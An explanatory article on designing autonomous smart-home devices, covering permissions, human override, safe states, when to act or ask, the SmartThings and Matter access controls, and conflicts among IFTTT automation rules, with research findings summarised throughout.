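# How networked devices that act on their own should be designed: permissions, coordination and human override

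## Devices that act on their own and the choices their designers face

An autonomous device is a networked physical device that starts or changes an action without a person's command for that action. Examples include thermostats that learn a household's habits, insulin pumps that adjust their own dose, robot vacuums and driverless cars. All of them are part of the Internet of Things, the usual name for everyday objects with a network connection. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (Loke, 2019) lists three components of such an object besides the connection: sensors, some computing power, and actuators, which are the parts that change the physical world, such as a motor, a valve, a lock or a heater. Because of the actuators, an error can be more serious than a wrong entry in a calendar program; it can leave a house unlocked, for example.

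People buy these devices so they can give fewer commands, which means designers have to build in every choice that users no longer make themselves.

### From a switch to an assistant

With a plain switch, a person decides which electric heater runs, how hot, and when. With a timer set for six in the morning, the heater starts while the person sleeps, but it is still following a command the person gave the night before. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software that takes the initiative, makes the same distinction between following a preset command and taking the initiative. The timer's rule fully specifies the trigger, so there is nothing left to decide at six.

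A trigger-action rule, an automation of the form "if this happens, do that", goes a little further than a timer. The person chooses the action, and events determine when it happens, as when the heater starts whenever a sensor reads below 18 degrees. Tang and colleagues would still class this with the timer, but the difference matters for safety because nobody can tell in advance when the heater will run or what else will be going on in the house.

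A learning thermostat also chooses the target temperature. It estimates from past adjustments when people are at home and what temperature they like, then heats to a temperature nobody specified. A language-model assistant, which uses a large language model to turn ordinary speech into device commands, can even choose which heater to use. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,100 test tasks in simulated homes, gives the example of a user who says "it feels a bit chilly" and wants the rooms they usually use set to last night's temperature. Before turning on any heater, the assistant has to check the current state of the home, retrieve last night's setting and work out which rooms the user usually uses. The best model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 85.2% of all tasks on average but only 64.0% of those that required a scheduled or triggered automation. Newer models have appeared since.

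Better models will not remove the whole difficulty, because users sometimes have no precise command in mind. One participant in the user studies of *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) liked that the assistant could carry out "make it like a movie theater", but admitted to having no clear idea what that meant. *PEC-Home* (2026) describes how people who have lived with an assistant for a while also shorten their commands, leaving out the room, the device, the operation and finally the setting, so the assistant has to supply the missing details.

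### The path of a command

Suppose the heater has a learning thermostat and an assistant. A sensor measures 17 degrees and sends the reading to the controller, a small computer inside the thermostat, which compares it with a target. The controller reports to the hub, the box or cloud service through which apps and assistants reach the devices in a home. The hub sends the reading to a company's cloud servers, where the learned schedule or the language model runs. The servers send a new target back through the hub to the controller, which closes a relay to turn on the heater. A simple thermostat needs only the sensor, the controller and the actuator. The longer path also allows a phone app, a guest's speaker or a power company to reach the thermostat.

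Somewhere on this path, a designer has to provide for two separate checks. Authentication establishes who is asking, while permission, or authorisation, applies a rule about which party may make which device do what, and under which conditions. A houseguest can prove who she is and still not be allowed to open the medicine cabinet. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, listed both checks as open problems in *Internet of Things*, a talk at the US Department of Energy (Cerf, 2017). He asked who or what can control a device, configure it or receive its data, how a house tells residents from guests and parents from children, and what happens after the guests leave. A password alone cannot handle that last case, because the guest still remembers it.

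The standard answer is least privilege, the principle that each party gets only the permissions its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among its principles for secure computers. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, extends it to "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an assistant well.

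The hub is a natural place for such limits, since most commands pass through it. Home Assistant, a widely used open-source hub, can restrict a language model to the devices the householder has exposed to it, and bars it from administrative work. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) considered that interface but rejected it as too limited for its experiments. The paper instead gave its assistant an access token that simulated a privileged user and that an authorised person could revoke at once. It used handwritten tools to narrow what the assistant could do, and kept critical devices out of the test home. This choice shows why least privilege is hard to maintain, since narrower permissions are safer but let the assistant do less. A check at the hub also can't stop commands that bypass it, such as those sent from a manufacturer's cloud straight to its own lock, so such a lock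 needs its own check.

Coordination suits the hub because the hub can hold the state of several devices at once. A heater's controller, for example, has no record of an open window across the room. Devices with different owners share no hub, so they need a common service or common rules to coordinate.

An override is a person's command that stops, reverses or replaces what a device has chosen to do. Its place on the path between the person and the device determines what has to be working for it to succeed. An override in a phone app may depend on the phone, the network, the cloud and the hub, while a button on the heater, like the emergency stop on a factory machine, depends on very little. Cerf's slides include the related requirement that a house keep working when its internet access is down. However, anyone who can reach a button can use it, which is fine on a heater but wrong on the outside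 of a front door.

### Safe states

A device needs a safe state, the condition it falls back to when it fails, loses contact or cannot determine what to do, for example because a sensor has broken or a request makes no sense. For a heater, the safe state is usually off, because the room takes hours to cool, which leaves time for someone to notice. In a hard frost, a designer might prefer a low setting that keeps the pipes from bursting.

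A lock must end up either open or closed, with no neutral "off" state. Cerf's slides name fire, break-in and medical emergency as cases for emergency access. The door should be open if there is a fire or a resident has collapsed, but closed during a break-in, at least until the police arrive. A flat battery does not indicate which of these emergencies, if any, is happening. A mechanical design can solve part of the problem. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which lets people leave but keeps outsiders from entering. An inside handle that always turns gives a front door the same property. Residents can then escape a fire and intruders are kept out, but paramedics still cannot get in.

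How a device should respond to a failure also depends on the kind of failure. A lock that has lost its internet connection but still has power can keep accepting its owner's code, so it need not act as if it were broken. A car in moving traffic is a harder case, since even stopping can block a lane.

### When to act, and when to ask

Usually nothing has failed, and the device has only an uncertain estimate of what somebody wants. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out how a device should act on such an estimate. His test case was LookOut, a program that scanned an opened email, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar.

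His analysis starts from four outcomes, because the program may act or not and the person may want the action or not. Let $p$ be the probability that the person wants it. Let $B$ be the benefit of a right act, meaning how much better off the person is with a wanted action than without it, and let $H$ be the harm of a wrong act, meaning how much worse off the person is with an unwanted action than if the device had left things alone. Acting is the better bet when $pB$ exceeds $(1-p)H$, which gives the threshold

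$$p^* = \frac{H}{H + B}.$$

The device should act only if $p$, the probability that somebody wants the action, is above the threshold $p^*$, which is the harm of a wrong action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a right one. If a window blind comes down against the sun when nobody wants it to, the result is a small annoyance. With a harm of 1 and a benefit of 4, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20, so the blind should move even on a one-in-four chance that somebody wants it to. A front door that unlocks as a resident walks up saves a few seconds, but unlocking it wrongly lets a stranger into the house. With a benefit of 5 and a harm of 500, the threshold is 500/505, or about 0.99. These numbers are invented, but the thresholds depend only on the ratio of harm to benefit.

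Two of Horvitz's principles are that users should be able to stop a service easily and that designers should limit the harm from wrong guesses. If an override button by the window halves the harm of a wrong move, the blind's threshold for acting drops from 0.20 to 0.11, and the device can safely do more on its own. An override helps much less with the door, because locking it again does not remove anyone who has already come in.

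A third option is to ask, which interrupts the person and delays the action. Let $c$ be the size of that burden, and suppose the person answers at once and correctly. Asking is then worth $pB - c$. It beats doing nothing when $p$ is above $c/B$, and it beats acting without asking when $p$ is below $1 - c/H$. If $c$ is 1, the door should ask whenever the probability is between 0.20 and 0.998, which covers nearly every case in which it would do anything. The blind should never ask, because the interruption and delay are as bad as the mistake the question would prevent.

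*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model agents. An agent should ask only if the answer would improve its choice by more, on average, than the burden of asking. At a probability of 0.3, the answer is worth 1.5 for the door and 0.7 for the blind, so if the burden of asking is 1, only the door should ask. In the paper's experiments, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The tasks were guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, so the results only indirectly support using the method in household devices.

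This result depends heavily on the assumption that the answer is correct, so a confirmation request protects a house only as well as the authentication behind it. Suppose that one time in a hundred, when no resident wants the door open, the question reaches the wrong person or a tired resident taps "yes" anyway. That adds an expected harm of 5 to every such question and raises the probability at which asking becomes worthwhile from 0.20 to 0.60.

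Errors in the estimate of $p$ matter just as much. If a lock's software puts the probability at 99.5% when the true figure is 95%, the lock will open under the rule, and each opening will lose about 20 units on average for a possible gain of 5. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in a similar threshold, used in software that offers unrequested help with coding, writing and daily tasks. When the probabilities did not match real frequencies, a threshold computed from costs scored 46.8 on F1, a combined measure of false alarms and missed chances to help, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 80.7. Such errors are worst at the door, because the rule there depends on distinguishing 98% from 99.5%, and a household would need hundreds of recorded arrivals to check that the software can do so.

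The rule also does not account for time. Horvitz found that LookOut's users wanted time to read a message before accepting help with it, and more time for longer messages. Tang and colleagues point out that a fixed probability threshold is not always the best policy, because a device that holds back can still act later with more evidence. For example, a blind can wait five minutes to check whether the room empties, and the delay does little harm.

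A more basic problem is that the threshold has no term for permission. A device that relied on it alone would open the door for anyone if it was certain enough that they wanted to come in and their entry seemed harmless enough. Tang and colleagues therefore treat permission as a limit that no benefit can outweigh. The device first discards every action that nobody has authorised or that carries too high a chance of severe harm, then weighs the benefits and drawbacks of those that remain. If it does not know whether it has permission, it may ask but may not act. Past acceptance does not count as permission either, so a resident who has accepted ten automatic unlockings has not authorised the eleventh unless the system has recorded and verified that permission.

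### Who answers for the result

Even a well-chosen threshold lets some wrong acts through, and somebody has to answer for them. In *Social and Ethical Behavior in the Internet of Things*, Berman and Cerf (2017) asked who is accountable, and to whom, when a "smart" system fails, is hacked or has effects nobody intended. Their column appeared a few months after malware had used millions of connected devices to attack part of the internet's directory service. They noted that people expect a car's manufacturer to answer for faulty anti-lock brakes, but they left open who should answer for a crash once the car drives itself.

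The column calls for penalties for misuse and a legal framework that would establish what counts as appropriate behaviour for an autonomous device, who is responsible for that behaviour, and who may enforce compliance, how and on what grounds. It warns against both restricting the technology too early and waiting until it is too mature to incorporate protections. The column does not assign liability to anyone, which limits its use as a guide to law. In an interview with Science Node, Berman said that the Internet of Things needs both social mechanisms to enforce responsibility and technical designs with safety and security built in.

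When a heater overheats a room, the cause may lie with the sensor's maker, the hub's software, a cloud service, a guest's phone or the resident, and a court cannot determine which if the system never recorded whose command reached the actuator. Any autonomous device therefore raises questions that are both legal and technical: who may command it and who can revoke that permission; how it coordinates with other devices that act on the same room, road or body; and who can override it, from where, and with how much of the system still working.

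## Samsung SmartThings and the permissions of smart-home apps

Many of the commands sent to devices in a connected home come from apps by developers the householder doesn't know. Samsung's SmartThings, which combines a hub, a cloud service and a phone app, was early to accept apps from outside developers, and its store held 521 of them in July 2015. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined how the platform limited what each app could do, and found that more than half of the apps studied could do more than their task required.

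### How an app got access to a lock

SmartThings ran its apps in the cloud. To operate a lock, for example, an app sent commands to a device handler, software that represented the lock, and the handler passed them through the hub to the lock itself. The platform grouped everything that devices could do into 64 capabilities. A capability could contain commands, which change a device, and attributes, which report its state. The lock capability contained two commands, lock and unlock, and one attribute, the lock's position. The battery capability contained no commands, only an attribute for the charge level.

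Each app's code listed the capabilities the app needed. When a user installed the app, SmartThings searched the home for devices that supported those capabilities, and the user chose which of these devices the app could use. The screen showed the matching devices but not the capabilities the app had requested.

One app in the store locked the front door automatically. It needed only the lock command, but the smallest permission its developer could request was the whole lock capability, which also let the app unlock the door. The two commands carry very different risks, since misusing lock can shut residents out of their home and misusing unlock can let in a burglar.

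Once the householder picked the front-door lock, the app also received every capability that the lock's handler supported, including those its developer had never requested. The standard handler for locks that use Z-Wave, a radio protocol for home devices, supported seven capabilities, and one of them covered the door codes. An app made to shut the door could therefore create a new code to open it, and its developer could not decline that power.

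### How common the excess was

Fernandes and colleagues obtained the source code of 499 apps and 132 device handlers. They could not easily observe the apps running in Samsung's cloud, so they wrote a program that analyzed each app's code and listed the commands and attributes it used. They then compared this list with the commands and attributes included in the capabilities the app requested. In 276 apps, or 55%, the capabilities included some that the app did not use. The program wrongly flagged some apps that assembled the names of commands while running. It flagged 26 of these, and a check by hand found excess privilege in only two. Even if the total of 276 includes the other 24, about half of the apps held privileges they did not use.

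The second cause, access to the whole device, gave 213 apps (43%) capabilities that they had neither requested nor used. This number is a minimum because the extra capabilities depend on which devices a home contains, and the researchers assumed the compatible device handlers with the fewest capabilities. Both causes could affect the same app.

Attackers can exploit privileges that an app has but doesn't use. The researchers demonstrated this with an existing app that let people lock and unlock their doors from a phone. They first used a link to the genuine SmartThings login page to steal the app's access token, the digital key that let the app send commands to a home. They then sent a command to store a new door code, although the app had no button for this. The lock accepted the code because the app's software passed on any command it received and the platform had already granted the app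 the door-code capability. A burglar with such a code could still get in after the developer had repaired the app, or while the hub was offline.

For another attack, the researchers wrote an app that requested only permission to monitor batteries. A householder who let it check the lock's battery also let it read every message the lock's handler sent, including some that contained new door codes in plain text. The app then sent the codes out by text message. When the researchers described a battery monitor to 22 SmartThings users, 17 were interested in installing it and 20 picked the door lock as a device it should monitor, but only three thought it could send their door codes to someone else. The survey was small and the installation hypothetical, but the participants were home-automation enthusiasts, and ordinary buyers would probably have known less.

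Some attacks needed no capability, because the platform did not check which app or device had raised an event. A malicious app could fake a carbon monoxide event from a real detector, and a legitimate alarm app would then sound the siren. Requiring permission to operate the siren did not prevent this, because the alarm app had that permission.

SmartThings replied in April 2016 that a dedicated team reviewed new and existing apps, and that the company was continuing to limit access to what each authorised action needed. Tightening the rules could break some apps, because 68 of the 499 already relied on functions they had never requested. One of them played music when a door opened and also switched the speaker on. If its developer had requested the switch capability, the user would have had to pick the same speaker on two identical screens. The delay in fixing the permissions had therefore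 given some honest developers a reason to rely on the flaw.

### What people want to control

People who share a home need permissions as much as apps do, but smart-home products offered them few options in 2018. Google's Nest thermostat gave each additional user full control or none, and the August lock divided users into owners and guests. For *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) asked 425 people in the United States which permissions they would prefer. Each participant considered one of 22 functions, such as seeing whether the lights were on, and decided whether each of six people should be able to use it always, sometimes or never. The six were a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour.

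The answers differed sharply between functions of the same device. Averaged over the six people, 32.5% of participants would never let the person play music through a voice assistant, while 59.7% would never let the person order goods online with it. With a smart lock, 25.6% would never let others answer the door remotely (an average that excludes the 8-year-old), but 76.8% would never let others delete the lock's record of who had come and gone, so a single permission for the whole lock cannot fit both preferences.

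Relationships mattered just as much. Averaged over the functions, 93.5% of participants would always give access to a spouse, compared with 18.1% for a visiting relative, 10.3% for a babysitter and 0.7% for a neighbour. These preferences did not always follow a simple ranking by trust. Participants generally trusted relatives slightly more than babysitters, but 57.1% would never let a visiting relative see live video of the home, compared with 33.3% for a babysitter, who might need it to look after a child.

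Many of the "sometimes" answers depended on the situation. For example, a neighbour might need to see who is at the door while the family is on holiday. About two-thirds of those asked about the lawnmower thought the time of day should matter, and 81% of those asked about live video thought the camera's location should matter. The presence of other people was harder to turn into a rule. Some participants would allow more when they were at home to supervise, while others would allow less because a guest could ask them instead.

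The decimals in these percentages overstate their precision. Each of the 22 functions was judged by only about 19 of the 425 participants, so one person's answer changes a result by about five points. The participants were also imagining the situations, and some had never used such devices. The broad contrasts, such as the one between answering the door and deleting its log, are large enough to hold despite both problems.

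### One administrator, several residents

Every participant answered as the person who grants access, not as the babysitter, teenager or spouse who lives with devices that somebody else administers. In many homes one resident chooses the devices, sets them up, keeps the main account and decides what access the others get. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, observed that the technology was often poorly designed for several users and sometimes lacked even basic access control.

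The administrator also learns about the other residents. A lock that records which code opened it shows when each of them leaves and returns, and an indoor camera shows much more. He and colleagues give the example of a parent who tracks a teenager, and they suggest that some residents may try to get around the controls to correct a power imbalance that the devices created.

The most serious case is an abusive partner, whom He and colleagues list among the threats from people with legitimate access to a home. They cite 2017 research by Matthews and colleagues on how survivors of partner abuse protect their privacy and security. The survey by He and colleagues did not measure such abuse, and its results for spouses describe couples who trust each other. Participants wanted their spouses to have full access because they trusted them and thought marriage should be equal. Some worried that a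 lock that wrongly refused a spouse would start an argument.

Least privilege gives little protection here, since the person who sets the permissions may misuse them. An abusive administrator does not need to steal a door code or plant a malicious app. Giving both partners full access, as most participants would, prevents one from controlling the house alone, but it also opens the cameras and locks to an abusive partner who did not set them up. A log that nobody can delete can preserve evidence of an unwanted entry, but it also records every time the abused partner goes out. If the partner who moves out after a separation keeps the administrator's account, that person may still be able to unlock the door or turn off the heating from another address.

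Device design can address some of this. Physical controls let residents use lights and heating without an account, and a reset procedure on the device can remove a former partner's access. Like an override button, a lock's reset should be reachable only from inside the home, although that does not help when the abuser lives there.

### Access control in the Matter standard

The permissions in the 2016 study were part of one company's cloud. Matter, a standard launched in 2022 and backed by Amazon, Apple, Google, Samsung and others, puts a list of permissions on the device itself. A Matter lock checks each command from a controller, such as a hub or a phone, against its own list, so a second hub cannot avoid the check by bypassing the first.

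Matter.js, an open-source implementation of the standard, reproduces the access rules of version 1.5.1. Each entry in the list names one or more subjects, a privilege level and one or more targets, along with the method by which the subject must authenticate itself. A subject is usually a controller with its own certificate. A target can be a part of the device, a type of device or a cluster, which is Matter's term for a group of related functions and resembles a SmartThings capability. There are four privilege levels in use, and each includes the ones below it:

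| Level | What it allows |
|---|---|
| View | Reading the device's state |
| Operate | Using its main functions |
| Manage | Changing its lasting settings |
| Administer | Reading and editing the access list |

This structure can fix the fault that gave an app access to the whole device. If a battery monitor has its own identity on the network, an administrator can give it View on the cluster that reports the battery and nothing else. The monitor then could not read door codes or issue commands. According to the *Access Control Guide* in Matter's software development kit, reading events also requires View by default, so an app without that permission cannot listen to a device's events.

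The repair is limited because the list identifies controllers, not the apps or people behind them. *CSA Matter 1.6 Release*, by Montenegro, Son and colleagues, explains that SmartThings sets up and controls Matter devices through its hubs, televisions and phone app. If a SmartThings hub has the Operate privilege on a lock, the lock receives the same authenticated command whether it came from a resident, a guest or an automatic-locking app. The platform's own software still has to check which functions each app may use and whether an event is genuine. The same limit applies when an outside AI agent sends commands through the hub, or when a manufacturer's cloud fails to check who is asking.

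The standard also still groups functions coarsely. By default, any command requires Operate, so an app that can lock a door can also unlock it unless the standard sets a stricter level for unlocking. Householders cannot separate the two permissions themselves, because an entry can target a cluster but not a single command within it. A stricter level for unlocking, such as Manage, would solve the problem for apps, but a guest who needed to open the door would then also be able to change the lock's settings, because each level includes more than one kind of action.

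Matter does have a way to forbid individual commands, but it is meant for devices that a company manages for its customers, such as a router from an internet provider. Such a device can carry a list of restrictions that binds even administrators, though the owner can ask the company to review them. The restrictions apply to a whole fabric, Matter's term for a network of devices and controllers under common administration, so they cannot stop one app from unlocking a door while letting a resident on the same fabric unlock it.

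An entry also has no field for time, so a babysitter's permission for Friday evening remains valid at all hours until an administrator deletes it. A hub can add the entry on Friday and remove it at midnight, but the permission stays if the hub is offline then. It is safer for the lock to store the end time and enforce it with its own clock. Kwikset's Kevo lock already let owners grant access for a limited period when He and colleagues surveyed the market, so the idea is practical. The entry also lacks fields for the user's age and the presence of a supervising adult, two other conditions that participants wanted.

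Reading or editing a device's access list requires the Administer privilege. According to the Matter SDK guide, controllers become administrators when someone sets the device up, which favours whoever installed it. A resident whose phone has the Operate privilege can open the front door, but that privilege doesn't let them see who else can. The device reports every change to the list and which administrator made it, but reading those reports also requires Administer. A separate read-only privilege would let residents see who has access to their home. It would not remove an abusive administrator, but it would make it harder to add someone secretly.

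The current version of Matter is 1.6, which the Matter Handbook dates to June 2026. Its main addition to access is Joint Fabric, which the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control* describes as a way for several controllers to administer one shared network. Previously, two residents who preferred different companies' systems had to share devices between separate networks. They can now run one network together, and a device added to it becomes available in both systems. Joint Fabric does not help a resident whom the existing administrator refuses to include, and the release announcement lists no time limits for entries in the access list.

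Version 1.6 also includes a provisional feature that could supply some of the missing context. Montenegro and colleagues describe sensors that can distinguish adults from children and detect whether someone is walking, is sleeping or has fallen. A hub could use such a sensor to let a child operate a device only while an adult is in the room. The same sensor would show an administrator when the other residents are asleep, so a rule that protects a child could increase surveillance of everyone else.

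### Whether finer permissions ask too much

Setting permissions for all 22 functions and all six people in the 2018 survey would require 132 decisions, before considering time or place. The SmartThings researchers noted that AllJoyn, a competing system, allowed separate permissions for each part of a device, and they considered its setup a barrier for ordinary users. By contrast, Apple's HomeKit in 2016 gave an app access to either every device in the home or none.

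However, a platform can enforce narrower permissions without asking users more questions. The battery monitor's code already listed the battery capability, so SmartThings could have granted only that without changing the screen the householder saw. Separate requests for locking and unlocking would have added at most one line of text. People struggled to understand the coarse permissions too, since only three of the 22 users recognised what the battery monitor could do with their door codes.

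Permissions for people require some choices, but defaults can remove much of the work. He and colleagues reduced their results to nine suggested rules. For example, anyone at home may adjust the lights, nobody may delete the logs, and young children may use devices only under supervision. A new system could apply these rules according to each person's role and then ask a few questions about exceptions. A householder would label someone a babysitter once, and the hub would set that person's permissions on each device.

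The researchers proposed this process but did not build it, so they have evidence of what people want, but not of whether people would understand the result. Some of the defaults also fit people's answers poorly. One would bar all visitors from locks, doors and cameras, although 66.7% of those asked about the doorbell would sometimes let a babysitter answer it. Another would let visitors use devices only while they are in the house, which would stop a neighbour from using them to watch the house while the owners are on holiday.

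Where strangers could get in, a default that is too strict is usually safer than one that is too loose. Among participants who wanted to refuse a neighbour access, 64.1% said that allowing it by accident would be a major inconvenience. Wrongly refusing access to a lock can also be serious. When participants wanted someone to always be able to check whether a door was locked, 63.9% of answers rated a wrongful refusal as a major inconvenience, often because participants feared that a faulty system would lock people out. Visitors could therefore start without access to the door, provided that a parent can give a babysitter access to the doorbell for one evening in a single step and that anyone inside can always get out.

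## IFTTT and home automation rules that interfere with each other

Even if every app in a home has only the permissions it needs, two permitted actions can combine into something nobody intended. Householders can cause this when they set up trigger-action rules, for example on the web service IFTTT ("if this, then that"). An IFTTT rule, or applet, connects a trigger from one company's device or website to an action on another's. Wang, Datta and colleagues (2019) collected 315,393 public applets using 674 services for *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*. The person who writes an applet cannot know which other applets a household already runs.

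### An open window and a silent alarm

Suppose a household has set up three rules:

- The window rule: if the temperature passes 28 degrees, open the window. This cools the room on hot afternoons.
- The heater rule: if nobody is home, run the heater on a schedule. This keeps an empty house from getting damp.
- The alarm rule: if the window opens, switch the alarm off. This prevents a false alarm when someone airs the room.

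The family leaves for a week in May with the window closed and the alarm on. At six the next morning the heater starts, although the room is already at 24 degrees. The heater has no thermostat and warms the room by two degrees an hour, so the temperature passes 28 just after eight. The window opens, the hub reports this, and the alarm rule switches the alarm off. At nine the heater stops and the room cools, but no rule closes the window or turns the alarm back on, so the window stays open and the alarm stays off for the rest of the week, even though every device followed its rule.

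Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which one rule opens a window when the temperature rises above 30 degrees and another turns on the heater when Amazon's Alexa hears a certain phrase. Anyone who can get Alexa to hear that phrase can eventually open the window by heating the room, even without permission to control the window.

The window and the alarm are linked in software. A program can find this link by comparing their rules, because the window rule's action and the alarm rule's trigger both concern the window. The heater and the window are linked only through the air in the room. Neither rule mentions the other's device, and whether the link exists depends on the heater's power, the size of the room, the weather and the sensor's location. Light and sound can also link rules this way, for example when a lamp sets off a brightness sensor.

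Among the IFTTT applets, 64.8% could trigger another applet through a shared service, but only 3.2% could do so by changing the physical surroundings. The 3.2% figure would probably be higher among purely household rules, because IFTTT also connects email, calendars and blogs, which have no effect on a room.

Rules can also affect each other slowly through changes in the room. In the example, the window opens two hours after the heater starts, so a resident who tests the rules for ten minutes would notice nothing. Yu and Liu (2021) built a checker called TAPInspector that accounts for slowly changing quantities and delays in rules, which earlier methods had left out. They found nine new types of interference and confirmed them on two commercial platforms.

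### Chains, contradictions, loops and blocked conditions

Chains, in which one rule's action triggers another rule, are often useful. For example, when one rule unlocks a door, another can text the owner. The danger comes from chains that nobody planned. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) calls these covert rules. The family in the example has in effect installed a rule that nobody would have written: "if the heater runs long enough while we are away, switch the alarm off".

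In a contradiction, two rules send opposite commands to the same device. For example, one rule may unlock a door when a sensor detects motion, while another locks it every day at 11 pm. If the sensor detects motion at exactly 11 pm, both rules run, and the door may end up locked or unlocked, depending on which command the platform handles last. A related fault occurs when one rule's action triggers another rule that reverses it. One IFTTT applet turned the lights on when it detected motion, while another turned them off whenever a light came on.

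A loop occurs when rules keep triggering each other. Chi and colleagues describe a home where the lamps turn on when the brightness falls below 30 lux and off when it rises above 50. If daylight provides 25 lux and the lamps add 30, the room reaches 55 lux, the lamps turn off, the brightness drops to 25 and the cycle repeats. With these thresholds, lamps that add less than 20 lux cannot cause the loop. A household could therefore create the fault by buying brighter bulbs.

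A blocked condition prevents a rule from running. Suppose the family also has a rule that sends a message if a sensor detects motion while the alarm is on. Once the alarm rule switches the alarm off, a burglar can climb in without triggering the message. The opposite fault is a bypassed condition. A rule that opens the window only when someone is home gives no protection if an older rule opens it at the same temperature whether or not anyone is home.

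### How a checker searches for trouble

A model checker is a program that explores the situations a system can reach and looks for any that break a stated property. For the family's home, the property could be that the window is never open with the alarm off while nobody is home. Five yes-or-no facts describe this home: whether anyone is there, whether the heater is on, whether the room is above 28 degrees, whether the window is open and whether the alarm is on. Together they allow 2⁵, or 32, states. Each rule is a transition from one state to another, and so is each relevant physical effect, such as the heater warming the room. The checker starts with the family away and follows the transitions:

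| Step | What happens | Heater | Above 28 degrees | Window | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The family is away | Off | No | Closed | On |
| 1 | The schedule starts the heater | On | No | Closed | On |
| 2 | The heater warms the room | On | Yes | Closed | On |
| 3 | The window rule acts | On | Yes | Open | On |
| 4 | The alarm rule acts | On | Yes | Open | Off |

The last state violates the property, and the path to it shows how the rules combined. If the model also includes the weather's effect on the room's temperature, the checker finds a shorter path, because a hot day can cause the window to open without the heater. So removing the heater rule would not make the house safe.

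A better repair is to let the window rule act only when someone is home. However, another search would show that the window can open and the alarm can switch off while a resident is home, and the resident can then leave. The home also needs a rule that closes the window and turns on the alarm when the last person leaves, and the property being checked has to allow about a minute for this to happen.

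Larger homes are harder to search. Twenty devices that can each be on or off have 1,048,576 combinations, even before counting temperature and time. iRuler, the checker built by Wang and colleagues, reduces the work by tracking quantities such as temperature only at the values that appear in the rules. It also explores only a limited number of steps (15 in one example), so a clean result means only that the model contains no fault within that many steps.

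### What iRuler found on IFTTT

IFTTT's software is private, so the researchers had to infer from the descriptions on its website which actions could set off which triggers. They assumed that every action of a service could set off every trigger of that service, which gave 6,637 links. Many were false, such as one from locking a door to a rise in humidity. They labelled the links for 512 services by hand and trained a program to recognise the true ones. The version that missed the fewest true links removed 72% of the false ones and missed 9.2% of the true ones. Both figures include services used in training, so they probably overstate how well the program would do on new services.

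The researchers also could not see which applets each user had installed, so they assembled artificial sets of 2 to 60 rules. They built one group of sets by moving at random through the network of linked applets, favouring those with more installations. iRuler found at least one fault in 66% of these sets. The most common fault was duplication, in which several rules cause the same action. This is usually harmless if the action turns on a lamp, but dangerous if it injects medicine.

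In another test, the researchers assumed that each person who had published applets was running all of them at once. Without duplication, about one in five sets of at least ten applets had a fault. This is stronger evidence about real homes because one person wrote all the applets in each set, although that person may never have used them together.

Neither figure measures how many homes have a fault. IFTTT did not publish the applets' extra conditions or settings such as temperature thresholds, so iRuler treated any action that might set off a trigger as if it would. In a real home, the heater might be too weak to warm the room to 28 degrees, or a condition might stop the window from opening at night. Choosing rules by following links between applets also favours rules that can trigger each other, which probably raised the 66%. However, iRuler also missed some problems, because it could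 not check for blocked or bypassed conditions and its list of links was incomplete. The study does show that popular rules can interfere in many ways. In one set of 30, nine rules formed a loop, which a householder would struggle to spot by reading the rules.

Home automation rules can also be faulty on their own, so checking only how they interact would miss many mistakes. Nandi and Ernst (2016) examined 96 rules written by users of openHAB, an open-source home platform, and found that 80% had too few triggers to work correctly. For example, a rule meant to extend an awning when it is hot and sunny will fail if only a change in temperature triggers it and the sun comes out later.

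### Checking before installation or blocking at run time

Celik and colleagues built Soteria (2018), which checks apps before they run, and IoTGuard (2019), which adds code to apps so that it can check their actions as they happen. Both tools need the apps' source code, but iRuler does not.

A check before installation can warn the family while they are at home and can still change a rule. It can also cover rare events, such as a hot day in an empty house, without waiting for them to happen. But its result depends on its model of the home. According to Wang and colleagues, Soteria does not model where devices are or how they affect their surroundings, so its model has no link from the heater to the window. Adding such links makes false warnings more likely, because some heaters never warm the room enough. The household also has to repeat the check whenever it adds a rule or moves a device.

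When the command to open the window arrives, a run-time tool can check whether anyone is home and refuse the command if nobody is, without having to predict whether the heater will warm the room enough. But a refusal can leave the home in a bad state. If the tool blocks only the window command, the heater keeps warming a closed room. If it blocks only the command to switch off the alarm, the siren sounds in an empty house with the window open. The designer has to choose a safe state for each refusal, which here means turning off the heater as well. Like a permission check at the hub, the tool cannot stop a command that reaches a device by another route.

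The two approaches work well together because a check before installation can remove the faults the household can foresee, and a run-time check can catch those the model missed. Both still depend on someone stating which outcomes are unacceptable.

### How people misread rules

Householders can state those outcomes only if they understand what their rules do. Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, tested this understanding online with 153 people. They identified ten classes of bugs involving timing, the order of actions and users' mistaken expectations, then asked participants to predict what prewritten rules would do. Half of the rules contained a bug. For most of the ten classes, participants found it harder to predict correctly when a bug was present, which is when people most need to understand their rules.

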